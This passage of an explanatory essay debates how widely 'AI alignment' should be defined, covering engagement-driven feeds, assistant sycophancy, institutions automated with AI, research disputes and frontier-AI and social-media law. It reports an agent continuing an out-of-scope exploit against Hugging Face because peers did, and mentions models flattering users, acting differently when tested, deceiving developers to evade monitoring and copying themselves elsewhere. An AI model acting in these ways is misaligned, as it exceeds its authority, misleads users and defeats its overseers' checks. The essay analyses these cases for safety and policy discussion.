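The original essay anticipated part of the second objection. Vendrov and Nixon warned that a feed designed to calm people might suppress justified anger, such as anger at a government that had failed to prepare for a hurricane. A company that can reduce people's anger can also increase it. Vendrov and Nixon also feared that a kind and helpful feed would give people false confidence in AI generally.

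Shah's first objection is weaker than when he made it. Experiments have since shown that engagement ranking makes feeds angrier and barely more satisfying. His second objection has held up better, because Milli and colleagues found that ranking by what people say they want can make a feed more one-sided.

### Do today's agents change the last objection?

AI agents now do what Shah described. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, quotes METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, in which one agent noted that the exploit was outside the intended scope of its task but decided to continue because the task was otherwise impossible and it saw "peers doing it". This is a clear case of misalignment in the narrow sense. Krueger observes that today's agents still work more like tools, carrying out an instruction and then waiting for the next. Even an agent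 that works this way can choose means its developers never intended.

Now that such agents exist, there is less practical reason to study advanced AI through feeds. In 2019, a researcher who wanted to test alignment methods on a widely used system had few better options than feeds. Today she can test them on agents that plan, which are much closer to the systems she is worried about.

Feeds can rank posts without planning. X's feed, for example, uses a weighted sum of predictions. A feed trained for long-term engagement would come closer to Shah's description. Simulated feeds of this kind have learned to shift their users' tastes, but nobody has shown that a real feed does so.

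A company could also put a planning agent in charge of its feed and tell it to maximise viewing. The agent might then plan a month of clips that would gradually keep the viewer up later. This planning would make case 1 more harmful, but the agent still would not be misaligned by Shah's narrow definition. Although it would be acting deliberately, as he requires, it would be pursuing exactly the goal its designers had set.

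### Reasons to call them alignment problems

The most obvious reason to call the feed's harms an alignment problem is that the feed resembles the boat race. In both, software maximizes a number that is easy to measure, and somebody loses what they cared about. In experiments that Großmann cites, optimizing a proxy measure harder improved the real result at first and then made it worse. Something similar may happen to the viewer over an evening, since her watch time is probably a fair sign of enjoyment in the first ten minutes but not in the last ten.

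But the company in case 1 wants the watch time itself. Edelman and colleagues describe how a user's wish for connection becomes engagement for the feed, then daily active users for the company, and finally quarterly revenue for the market. The proxy argument holds for this chain as a whole, but in case 1 the mismatch is between the viewer and the company, whereas in the boat race it was between the designers and their software.

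LaCroix draws a useful distinction between three sources of misalignment: a badly specified objective, people's inability to see or check what a system is doing, and conflicts among the people it is supposed to serve. The boat race belongs under the first and the feed mainly under the last. Fixing one source does not necessarily fix the others, though they can make one another worse. For example, police software that uses past arrests as a proxy for crime has a badly specified objective, and the people it affects most have the least power to correct it.

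This supports the second reason for using the word, that a system which works against its users is misaligned with them even if it serves its operator. The claim is sound if the speaker names the users. A company told only that its feed is "misaligned" can take this to mean that the software is defective and truthfully deny it, but it would find it much harder to deny that the feed is misaligned with its viewers.

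The third reason is that researchers can use the same methods on both kinds of problem. GPT-4o's flattery was a failure of intent alignment, because OpenAI did not want it, and also a danger to users' judgement. A better way to tell whether a response benefited users or only earned a thumbs-up would have helped with both. Carroll and colleagues' work on AI that can change people's tastes likewise applies to both feeds and assistants. Still, problems that share methods can be different, just as doctors use the same scanners to look for tumours and broken bones but treat them differently.

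### Reasons not to

The main reason not to call these harms alignment problems is that the system obeys its operator, so making it more obedient would not help the viewer in case 1. The company's reason for wanting her to watch has to change, through law, competition or the way viewers pay.

Großmann gives another example of harm from obedient systems. Many public offices rely on writing taking effort. One person could always have sent an office hundreds of comments or applications, but hardly anybody had the time. With AI, this takes little time, and the office may be overwhelmed even though each assistant helped its user with something lawful. Retraining the assistants would be an awkward remedy, since none of the submissions is objectionable on its own. The office could more easily limit how many it accepts from each person.

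This argument shows that intent alignment is not enough, but intent alignment still matters, because a law about what AI systems may do has little effect if nobody can make the systems comply. For example, if a law required the feed to stop at a time the viewer had chosen, the company would need a feed that reliably obeyed that instruction.

The other reason is that a term covering every bad outcome doesn't identify a research problem. Christiano complained that the broad definition includes many problems that would exist without AI. It also fails to separate alignment from making AI more capable, because an AI that predicts the world better will tend to produce better outcomes too. Dai suggested including only problems that AI makes much worse or that AI design could help solve. This limit keeps the subject connected to AI but still leaves it broad. All three cases would probably qualify,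 and so would much else, including most of cybersecurity.

Großmann adds that if a bad outcome is itself the evidence of misalignment, nobody can test the claim that misalignment caused it. He imagines an AI that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. Everyone at the time might have called the AI aligned. If Transformers later caused severe harm, a definition based on outcomes would make the AI misaligned in retrospect. Courts avoid this in negligence cases by asking what a person could have known when they acted, and he thinks researchers should likewise define the alignment target before they look at the results.

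Alignment with users can meet this requirement. The viewer could tell the app at eight each evening that she wants to stop after ten minutes, and a researcher could count the nights on which the feed helped her do so. Her stated wish might not be her considered one, but it would be on record before anyone knew the outcome. Alignment with society is much harder to test this way because people disagree about what they want from their institutions, and their views change, perhaps partly because of AI.

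Case 3 has a further difficulty, because aligning each model does not ensure that a group of them is aligned. Großmann cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues with AI models trained to follow Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how its assistant should behave. When the models worked together as an organisation, they met business goals better than single models did but scored worse on ethics. Großmann acknowledges that the individual models in such studies may not have been fully aligned to begin with, but the results still show that a group of AI systems can behave worse than its members. He concludes that safety has to be established separately for the single model, the group, and the society around it.

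He thinks that problems outside alignment are likely to become a major source of harm, and that waiting for a solution to alignment could delay measures people need now. Readers could easily misread his title to mean that these problems matter less.

### Aligning institutions along with AI

If the fault lies in the goals of companies and agencies, one response is to try to align these institutions too. Edelman and colleagues aim to do this through what they call full-stack alignment, in which AI systems and the institutions around them both serve what people value. They acknowledge that "sociotechnical alignment", an existing name for this kind of work, could become an umbrella term that gives little guidance, and they try to avoid this by making specific proposals.

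One proposal is for what they call market intermediaries. An AI-run agency would bargain on behalf of thousands of users and pay companies according to how much those users benefit. Take the earlier choice between video A, with 9 minutes of watch time and a rating of 2, and video B, with 4 minutes and a rating of 8. At one cent of advertising per minute, the company earns more by showing A. If the agency also pays one cent for each rating point, the totals become

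A: 9 + 2 = 11 cents

B: 4 + 8 = 12 cents

and the company has a reason to show B. Nobody has to retrain its managers or appeal to their consciences. But the agency pays eight cents each time, which comes to $8 million a day for 100 million such choices, and the money would have to come from viewers who now watch for free. The rating would also become a new proxy measure, and the company would have a reason to inflate it, for example by asking for ratings straight after the funniest clip. Edelman and colleagues list resistance to this kind of manipulation as an open question.

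Their other main idea is to record people's values in more detail than clicks or rankings allow. They describe an experiment by Klingefjord and colleagues in which a language model interviewed Americans about hard cases, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. People who began with a slogan or a Bible verse often ended by describing what they would consider, such as whether she could talk to a mentor she trusted. Participants then judged which of these considerations was wiser in the circumstances. In a representative sample, 89% called the process and its result fair, even if their own value had not won. This is encouraging evidence that people can agree on how a chatbot should behave. Getting a company to give up revenue for the same values would be a much harder test. The researchers describe their own approach as mostly theoretical so far.

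Some proposals with similar names have a different purpose. *Institutional AI* (2026) treats alignment as a property of a whole system and proposes electronic institutions whose rules govern how AI agents behave towards one another. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) also recommends boundaries, rules and feedback, and describes alignment as a "governance challenge" that people must manage for as long as a system runs. Such rules might have restrained the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but they would do little for the viewer in case 1, because an institution, the company, already controls that viewer's feed.

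LaCroix comes closer to addressing her problem. He argues that institutions should decide how well aligned a system has to be, for whom, and what can be given up to achieve this, and that the people it affects should be able to contest the decision. For a feed, this could mean giving viewers a say in how the company sets the weights, but it would not settle which weights they should choose.

### Words, facts and remedies

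A simple way to find the verbal disagreements is to stop using the word "alignment" and see what disagreement is left. In case 1, very little is left, because Christiano and a critic of the company could both say that the feed does what the company wants and that the viewer wishes it didn't. They would still have to decide what to do about it.

In case 2, even without the word "alignment", people would still disagree about what the man would want on reflection, and about whether an assistant should try to find out or simply do as he asks. What he would want is partly a question of fact, which he could investigate by managing without the assistant for a month. Whether the assistant should try to find out is a question about paternalism, which no experiment would settle.

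Dai and Christiano both came to see their disagreement as partly verbal, but they also disagreed about what well-meaning AI would do. Shah, who joined the exchange, expected such an AI to realise easily that it should help people understand their values and avoid drastic, irreversible actions until they did. Dai thought giving that help would be much harder than realising it was needed. He also doubted that an AI could tell which actions were irreversible in the relevant sense before anyone knew what people valued. If Shah is right, intent alignment comes first because it makes the other problems easier to solve, whereas Dai's view implies that researchers need to start on those problems before they have such an AI to help them.

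Vendrov and Nixon's dispute with Shah is mostly about facts rather than terminology. Researchers could test whether a method developed on feeds, such as a way of learning from people's considered judgements, also improves the behaviour of agents. If it did, Shah would have less reason to keep the two subjects apart.

Case 3 involves both facts and remedies. Whether obedient AI systems would together leave people powerless is a forecast, and how we define the terms doesn't change its likelihood. But calling the problem an "alignment problem" suggests asking an engineer for help, while calling it a "structural risk" suggests asking a legislator. In case 1, either of them alone would probably fail. The engineer needs the company's permission to change the feed's weights, and a legislator who orders the company to serve its viewers' considered wishes needs someone who can work out what those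 wishes are.

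## Whether a wider scope helps or hinders AI safety work

Many of the people who could work on feeds, assistants and understaffed institutions could work on misaligned goals instead, so researchers and funders have to divide their time and money regardless of how "alignment" is defined. Supporters of a narrow scope fear that the slower harms will use up scarce resources and make the field's purpose less clear. Supporters of a wide scope expect work on these harms to produce methods, laws and allies that also help against misaligned AI.

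### Why some researchers want a narrow scope

In *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications* (2022), Christiano warned that companies could discredit alignment by using it to make bland products. He saw value in testing alignment methods on existing systems. The newly released ChatGPT often made up facts and defended them when challenged, and he thought training models to be honest would be good practice for later systems whose claims nobody could check. But if companies held up "extremely conservative and inoffensive" chatbots as successes of alignment, frustrated customers might turn against alignment in general. He put the risk of an irreversible catastrophe from AI at 10–20%, and didn't want a quarrel about company policies to undermine efforts to prevent it.

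The comments under Christiano's post contain some anecdotal support for his concern. One reader wrote that Stability AI had removed sexual images from its image generator's training data, which apparently made the model worse at drawing people, and that someone had bought a powerful computer to retrain it as a result. Another reader complained that alignment had turned into "forcing AI to express the correct politics", which is the reaction Christiano feared.

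His argument is about what to call the work. A researcher can accept it and still study the viewer's lost sleep in case 1, as long as nobody presents a better feed as proof that alignment is going well.

The word "catastrophic" raises a similar worry. If analysts use it for accidents that kill dozens of people, a legislator who hears that a model poses a catastrophic risk won't know whether to prepare for a bad train crash or a pandemic. "AI safety" is already ambiguous, since some people use it to mean preventing extinction and others to mean preventing self-driving car crashes. But analysts can cover more harms without broadening the meaning of "catastrophic". For example, they can study lost sleep and call it a moderate harm.

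Limited staff is a more direct reason for a narrow scope. Suppose 100 researchers work on misaligned goals, and a wider scope moves 20 of them to studying harms from feeds and assistants. If a quarter of their new work also helps against misaligned goals, the net loss to that problem is the work of 15 people. The wider scope would make up the loss if it attracted 15 new researchers to work on misaligned goals. Writers on both sides are guessing at how much of the work would overlap and how many new researchers would join.

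Widening the scope could require only a small shift in research effort. Chalkidis and Søgaard found so few papers from 2025 on harms to thinking or mental health that moving 1% of the other AI safety papers to these harms would triple their number.

### Why others want a wide one

In *Existential AI Safety is NOT separate from near-term applications*, Casper agreed with Christiano about the possible backlash but wanted the field to do more near-term work. His first reason was that harms short of extinction matter in themselves, as health and poverty do.

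He also expected this work to carry over to AI safety. Engineers trying to make feeds good for people would have to get better at telling what people truly want from what they seem to want. Governments trying to limit AI weapons would have to agree on laws and penalties for deadly AI. Even the bureaucracy needed to deal with discriminatory software might later slow the release of a dangerous system. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* supports the technical part of this claim, arguing that lessons from current models apply to more powerful ones and that a method that shows no sign of working now is unlikely to work later.

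However, some problems with advanced AI have no close counterpart in ordinary products. Self-driving cars usually crash because they are unable to drive safely. Researchers who study misaligned goals worry about a system that can behave safely, but recognises when someone is testing it and acts differently afterwards. A recommendation feed also has to learn people's subtle tastes, whereas preventing a takeover depends mostly on people's simple wishes, such as staying alive and in charge. A system could understand these wishes and still not act to satisfy them.

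Casper's last reason was that the field needed allies. Several people outside it had told him that they felt dismissed, and a deep learning researcher who commented on his post agreed that the community could seem "cliquey and dismissive". Another reader argued that safety researchers would have more influence if they kept their distance from critics of present harms, because the engineers who build AI often see those critics as scolds. Casper called it "overwhelmingly clear" that neglecting near-term work causes more backlash than bland chatbots do, but he supported this only with impressions and conversations. He and this reader may each be right about a different audience.

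Some people go further and consider improving today's feeds the top priority, even for those who worry mainly about advanced AI. They argue that feeds control so much of what people see that better ones would help with almost every other problem. For example, measles killed about 140,000 people in 2018, although a vaccine exists. Better recommendations that prevented a tenth of those deaths would have saved 14,000 lives. Better feeds might also draw scientists into work on long-term dangers.

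But the tenth is an assumption, and the argument doesn't show that improving feeds would save more lives than putting the same effort into something else, such as advertisements for vaccines. Vendrov and Nixon, who also wanted more work on feeds, guessed that solving the problem would reduce the risk from advanced AI by at most 0.1%. A feed that promotes good causes is also still designed to change what people want, which may be objectionable even if the causes are good.

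Someone who cares only about extinction could have another reason to work on present harms. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political effects of existing AI could make other existential risks worse. It does not estimate how likely this is, leaving that to later research.

### People already harmed

Other critics think present harms deserve priority whether or not the work carries over. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) collected similar complaints, including that biased software mostly hurts minorities, while elites are unlikely to suffer from AI until nearly everyone else has. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact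 prevent cultural imposition* adds that rich countries, by focusing on extinction, risk "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering", especially in the global South.

Bristow and colleagues trace much of the conflict to different estimates of how likely uncontrollable AI is, and some of it to different values. Researchers worried about extinction tend to want to protect as many people as possible, including future generations, while their critics tend to give priority to people who are already badly off. People who differ in this way could agree on every probability and still spend a budget differently.

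These critics are mostly concerned with discrimination, inequality and the mistreatment of workers. Their argument is a good reason to widen the field's scope, but a weaker reason to work on the three cases, because the viewer who stays up too late and the man with the well-written messages are not obviously among the worst off.

### Does worry about extinction crowd out other worries?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They registered their hypotheses in advance. One group read five news headlines and short opening texts about AI as an existential risk, a second read about its immediate harms, and a third read about its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the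 style of the *New York Times* to keep the style constant. Across the experiments, participants rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in the two experiments that asked about it. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which people still rated as more likely than existential ones.

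One result did suggest a distraction effect. In the second experiment, which had 3,000 participants, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The result narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests (P = 0.051). The third experiment, with 4,800 participants, found a small change in the opposite direction that was probably due to chance. Overall, the experiments are fairly good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make readers care less about present harms.

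But readers can worry more about extinction without worrying less about bias, while a regulator who spends more time on one has less for the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and institutions' agendas. The immediate harms that dominated people's concerns were also familiar ones, such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, so we can't infer much from them about captured attention or weakened autonomy.

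The evidence on policy is thinner. Narayanan, the computer scientist who wrote about Twitter's code, once believed the distraction argument but later said publicly that he had been wrong. In remarks quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, he said that campaigners for AI safety and AI ethics had often benefited from each other's efforts, although they were generally unwilling to work together. One of his examples was President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which dealt with bias, privacy and lost jobs at a time when extinction was in the news. This counts against the idea that talk of extinction displaces all other concerns, but nobody knows what the order would have contained without that talk.

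The post that quotes Narayanan claims the reverse, that disputes over AI ethics made "safety" such an unwelcome word in Washington that officials became harder to reach about extinction. This resembles Christiano's prediction, but the post offers no measurements. One reader also pointed out that Hoes and Gilardi's result doesn't settle whether concern about present harms reduces concern about extinction.

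Some critics also suspect that talk of extinction helps AI companies by attracting investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions whether such talk causes the investment, and whether the investment then draws attention away from present harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's success brought in the investment, and the faster development that followed made more people worry about extinction.

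Claims about funding have the least data behind them. Bristow and colleagues report that critics believe work on existential risk takes funding from work on present harms, and that some researchers on the other side dispute that there is any imbalance. A few grants are public. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after months of publicity about extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. So the publicity did not immediately end funding for such groups, but these grants can't show what the groups would have received without it. A proper test would follow many funders' budgets for several years to see whether new money for existential risk came from AI ethics or from unrelated causes.

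### Two literatures that seldom meet

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers on AI safety, most of them peer-reviewed. The largest group was about noise and outliers, meaning corrupted or unusual data that cause a model to make mistakes. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that the field was already broad, and warned that equating AI safety with extinction risk could drive away researchers, mislead the public, and turn people who doubt that risk against safety measures in general.

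The search method accounts for some of this breadth. It selected papers on AI that used words such as "safe", "robust" and "align", and "robust" brings in a lot of ordinary work on reliable software. It also left out most unpublished papers and the online forums where many people who worry about extinction publish. The breadth is also mainly in engineering. Research on noisy data, for example, may prevent accidents, but it won't reduce the harm from a feed that works as its owner intends.

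Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 papers on AI safety. A language model scored how seriously each paper discussed the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. The scores put 3,536 papers into four groups:

| How the paper treats the other field | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
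|---|---|---|---|
| Does not engage with it | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Places its concerns alongside its own without debating them | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Debates it and looks for shared problems | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Rejects its approach | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

The small numbers are approximate. When the researchers scored 272 papers themselves, they agreed with the model only moderately at first, and more closely after they read its reasons and revised some of their own scores. They also describe the first group as deliberately refusing to engage, which the scores can't establish. Someone writing about blurred photographs, for example, may have no reason to mention racial discrimination.

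Open hostility is therefore rare in research papers, but so is collaboration. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) pointed out that many principles of existential safety have present-day counterparts on which the two groups could work together. The fields also share problems, including how to learn what people value and how to tell whether a test measures what it should.

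Researchers who study only one field's problems may miss part of the cause of harms like those in case 2. The ethics papers cover emotional over-reliance on AI and the safety papers cover sycophancy, yet the two may be linked, since flattery seems to make people more willing to return to a chatbot. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found little contact between the fields, but their comparison can't establish whether the fields compete because they did not study funding, which they suspect may be a main source of the hostility.

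### One remedy for each case

Work on slower harms may also reduce the danger from misaligned goals, depending on the remedy. For case 1, suppose a law requires the company to let viewers set a nightly limit, and gives auditors access to check that the app keeps to it. The limit needs only a timer, so building it would teach engineers nothing about misaligned goals. The audits might be more useful, because once a regulator has the right to inspect one kind of AI system, legislators may find it easier to extend that right to systems that could do far more damage. But the auditors would need new skills, because checking a time limit is much easier than finding out whether an agent behaves differently when nobody is watching.

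In case 2, the developer could have the assistant ask the man for a rough draft and then comment on it. He would keep practising, as the students did with the version of GPT-4 that protected their learning. This would do little about misaligned goals, since an AI could coach writing well and still pursue aims of its own. Training assistants to be honest would do more, because people who supervise AI systems need true answers from them. Honesty training would not help the man, whose assistant never lied to him or flattered him, but it would help the users who asked Claude whether their suspicions were right and got emphatic agreement.

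For case 3, a government could run the test every year, making a tax office work without AI for a week, and keep enough trained staff to pass. Of the three remedies, this one would help most against misaligned goals. The office could switch off its AI and keep working, whether the system had developed goals of its own or was just serving the public badly. The test would help much less against a system that had already copied itself elsewhere. It would also be expensive, because the government would be paying people to stay good at work that AI does more cheaply. Private firms would probably refuse to do the same unless their competitors had to.

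Not every remedy for case 3 would help in this way. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that remedies for everyday harms seldom conflict with remedies for existential harms, but that remedies for different existential dangers often conflict. For instance, giving everyone their own powerful AI system might stop a few institutions from gaining all the power, but it would also make a dangerous system much harder to withdraw.

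The tax office exercise is a form of resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from failures. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central. They regard alignment as one defence among several. Since they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, they think society can't rely only on aligning models and restricting who has them. They also expect AI to change society only as fast as people and organisations can adapt, which would leave time to reform institutions.

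Someone who expects a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system will doubt that there is so much time, may think the system could defeat any prepared defence, and will still put preventing misaligned goals first. Kapoor and colleagues also made their argument while announcing a new research organisation that will work on resilience, so they have an interest in resilience being seen as important. But in a 2026 survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, *Hundreds of global technology experts call for resilience infrastructure and radical change*, the vast majority of the experts who responded also wanted institutions to lead a coordinated effort to build resilience.

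Resilience is useful even to people who disagree about how likely misaligned AI is. A tax office whose clerks can work without AI is better prepared for a misaligned system, a cyberattack, or a supplier that doubles its prices. But this kind of resilience would not help the viewer in case 1 get to sleep, so a field that focused mainly on it could still neglect her.

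## Where laws and company policies set the boundary

A law on AI risk has to define the harms it covers, and companies tend to measure the harms it names. California's and New York's laws on the most powerful models focus on sudden disasters. The European Union chose a wider definition. Other laws and court rulings deal with social media feeds and chatbots without mentioning catastrophe.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

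California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a public archive, gives the definition. A risk is catastrophic if a frontier model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

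- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

While revising these laws, legislators lowered the number of victims required. An earlier analysis by the California Assembly refers to more than 100 deaths. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes the original "critical harm" in New York's RAISE Act as at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. New York has since amended the act, which takes effect in January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the two states now use the same definition of catastrophic risk.

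A slow harm can exceed these numbers and still not qualify. Suppose video feeds keep 100 million people up late, and tiredness causes one extra fatal car crash a year for every million of them. The resulting 100 deaths a year would be about twice the threshold, but they would happen in 100 separate crashes, and no model would have helped with a weapon, committed anything like a crime or escaped anyone's control. The model that ranks the videos is probably also too small to count as a frontier model. By contrast, the law would cover an unsupervised AI agent destroying $1.1 billion of property in one cyberattack.

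Case 3, where institutions replace their staff, fails for similar reasons. Each AI system follows its instructions, and there is no single incident. SB 53 also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity, and that exclusion would apply to a federal agency that lawfully automated its offices.

California's law requires companies to report some events that hurt nobody, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. Companies must report such deception if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. State officials should therefore learn of some early signs of misaligned goals. A company would not, however, have to report that emotional dependence on its assistant was doubling every year. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of frontier models and their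 developers, but it does not have to review the definition of catastrophic risk.

### The EU's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act bans some kinds of manipulation by AI systems, regardless of the system's size. Article 5 covers subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique also leads someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

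*Recital 29* in the preamble to the EU AI Act interprets the ban on manipulative AI to include techniques that people notice but "are not able to control or resist". It also counts harms that accumulate over time, so the EU has no equivalent here of California's single-incident rule.

Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the ban applies even without intent to manipulate, but that meeting all its conditions together is hard and partly subjective. In Case 1, the viewer struggles to resist her video feed at midnight, but a regulator would still have to show that ranking by predicted watch time is a manipulative technique, rather than a good guess about what she will watch, and that her lost sleep is a significant harm. A companion app that answers a goodbye with a guilt-inducing remark is closer to what the ban describes.

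Cohen (2023) thought the proposed version of the Act was right to target hidden influence and the exploitation of vulnerable people, but was badly designed to address the threat from manipulative AI. The final text differs, so this criticism may not apply to it.

The EU regulates large feeds mainly through another law, the Digital Services Act. It requires the biggest platforms to assess risks to users' mental well-being and to offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling. The viewer in case 1 could switch to that feed if she knew about it and wanted to.

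### Systemic risk in the EU

The AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess systemic risks. These risks are specific to the models' most advanced capabilities, significantly affect the EU market and can spread widely through products built on the models. The definition covers effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it sets no minimum number of deaths.

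Companies can comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to always examine four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They carry out a full assessment before putting a model on the market. If they judge a risk unacceptable, they have to reduce it and assess the model again. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes this process as repeating until the risk is acceptable. The risk of harmful manipulation can therefore delay a release, although the company makes the initial judgement about its own model.

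The code defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. This would include a campaign to mislead voters, but probably not an assistant that learned to flatter people because they rewarded it, since nobody targeted those people.

Signatories must look for other systemic risks too, and the code's examples include public mental health, economic security and concentration of power. The code treats a risk as more likely to be systemic if it is hard to reverse or develops fast. Only the first factor helps the argument for including slow harms. The requirement that a risk be specific to advanced capabilities is a larger obstacle for case 2, because a much older model could probably have written passable messages to the man's girlfriend. Case 3 fits this requirement better, because a ministry could not replace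 its whole staff with weak models.

### Companion chatbots

American states have mostly regulated slower harms in laws separate from those on frontier models. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) noted that some states were considering bills on frontier models while others worked on bills about companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions. California passed both kinds of law within weeks of each other.

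SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind the user at least every three hours that it is not human and suggest a break. Someone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

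SB 243 applies even if no disaster has happened, but its rules are narrow. Legislators removed a provision that would have dealt with engagement more directly by restricting unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep chatting. The law would do little for the man in case 2, even if his assistant counted as a companion, because he is an adult and already knows that it is AI. It also doesn't require anyone to notify his girlfriend, who doesn't know.

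### The 2026 rulings on addictive design

Thousands of lawsuits in the United States accuse social media companies of designing their platforms to addict children. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). In June, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports, and both companies have appealed. A second test case in the same court ended without a verdict in early November, when Snap settled, as the other companies already had.

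In a case brought by New Mexico, a jury found in March that Meta had violated the state's unfair practices law 75,000 times. At the maximum of $5,000 per violation, the penalty came to $375 million. In August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta's platforms were also a public nuisance, a legal category for harms to the public such as pollution. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund for screening, treatment and education.

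Huamani and Schuettler (2026), in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, report that Judge Biedscheid compared the platforms to factories and the psychological harm to their pollution. Under this approach, a state can add up small harms across many children and act on the total, without tracing a catastrophe to one event. Frontier AI law has no similar way to add up small harms.

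Biedscheid also limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month, about three hours a day. But he did not restrict autoplay, infinite scroll or algorithmic recommendations, because restricting only Meta would put it at a disadvantage to competitors that also use them. The order applies only in New Mexico, and Meta has said it will appeal.

A larger settlement deals with competition more directly. In August, Meta agreed on terms with 51 attorneys general, subject to court approval. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists default limits of two hours a day and no use between midnight and 6 a.m. for users under 18, which only a parent can lift. If other platforms accept similar terms, the daily limit falls to one hour and the night block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Meta can accept stricter limits more easily once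 its rivals have them too. The Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026) gives Meta's minimum payment as $12.1 billion over ten years, with another $5 billion if competitors adopt comparable protections.

Minors will also be able to choose a non-personalised feed. The viewer in case 1 is an adult, so none of these limits applies to her. If she were 16, her app would now stop at midnight, an hour before she gave up.

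These cases provide less scientific evidence than readers might infer from the sums involved. Settlements produce no finding about what caused the harm, and the main verdict is under appeal. The plaintiffs also blamed several features at once, and a court can order a company to pay for their combined effect without determining how much of the harm came from ranking. Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's digital lives, told Huamani and Schuettler that the evidence for each feature will be weaker when researchers test them one by one, because the combination matters most.

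### What companies have promised

SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so the promises about catastrophic risk in those frameworks can become enforceable. A company that promises elsewhere to protect users' independence takes on no duty under SB 53.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework originally tracked persuasion as one of four dangerous capabilities, with a limit above which the company would not release a model. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and instead addressed it through its rules on model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. The revised framework tracked a capability only if it could plausibly cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm also had to be measurable, new compared with existing tools,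 and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

These criteria closely resemble the tests of severity, evidence, irreversibility and what AI adds, but a capability has to meet every criterion. Few slower harms could meet them all. Emotional dependence, for example, builds up gradually, and people can often recover from it.

OpenAI deals with emotional reliance separately. In October 2025, it said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. It estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, or 1.2 million people if it has 800 million weekly users. The announcement set no score that a model had to reach before release. Even without one, outsiders can ask about the test results, and a company can improve its model.

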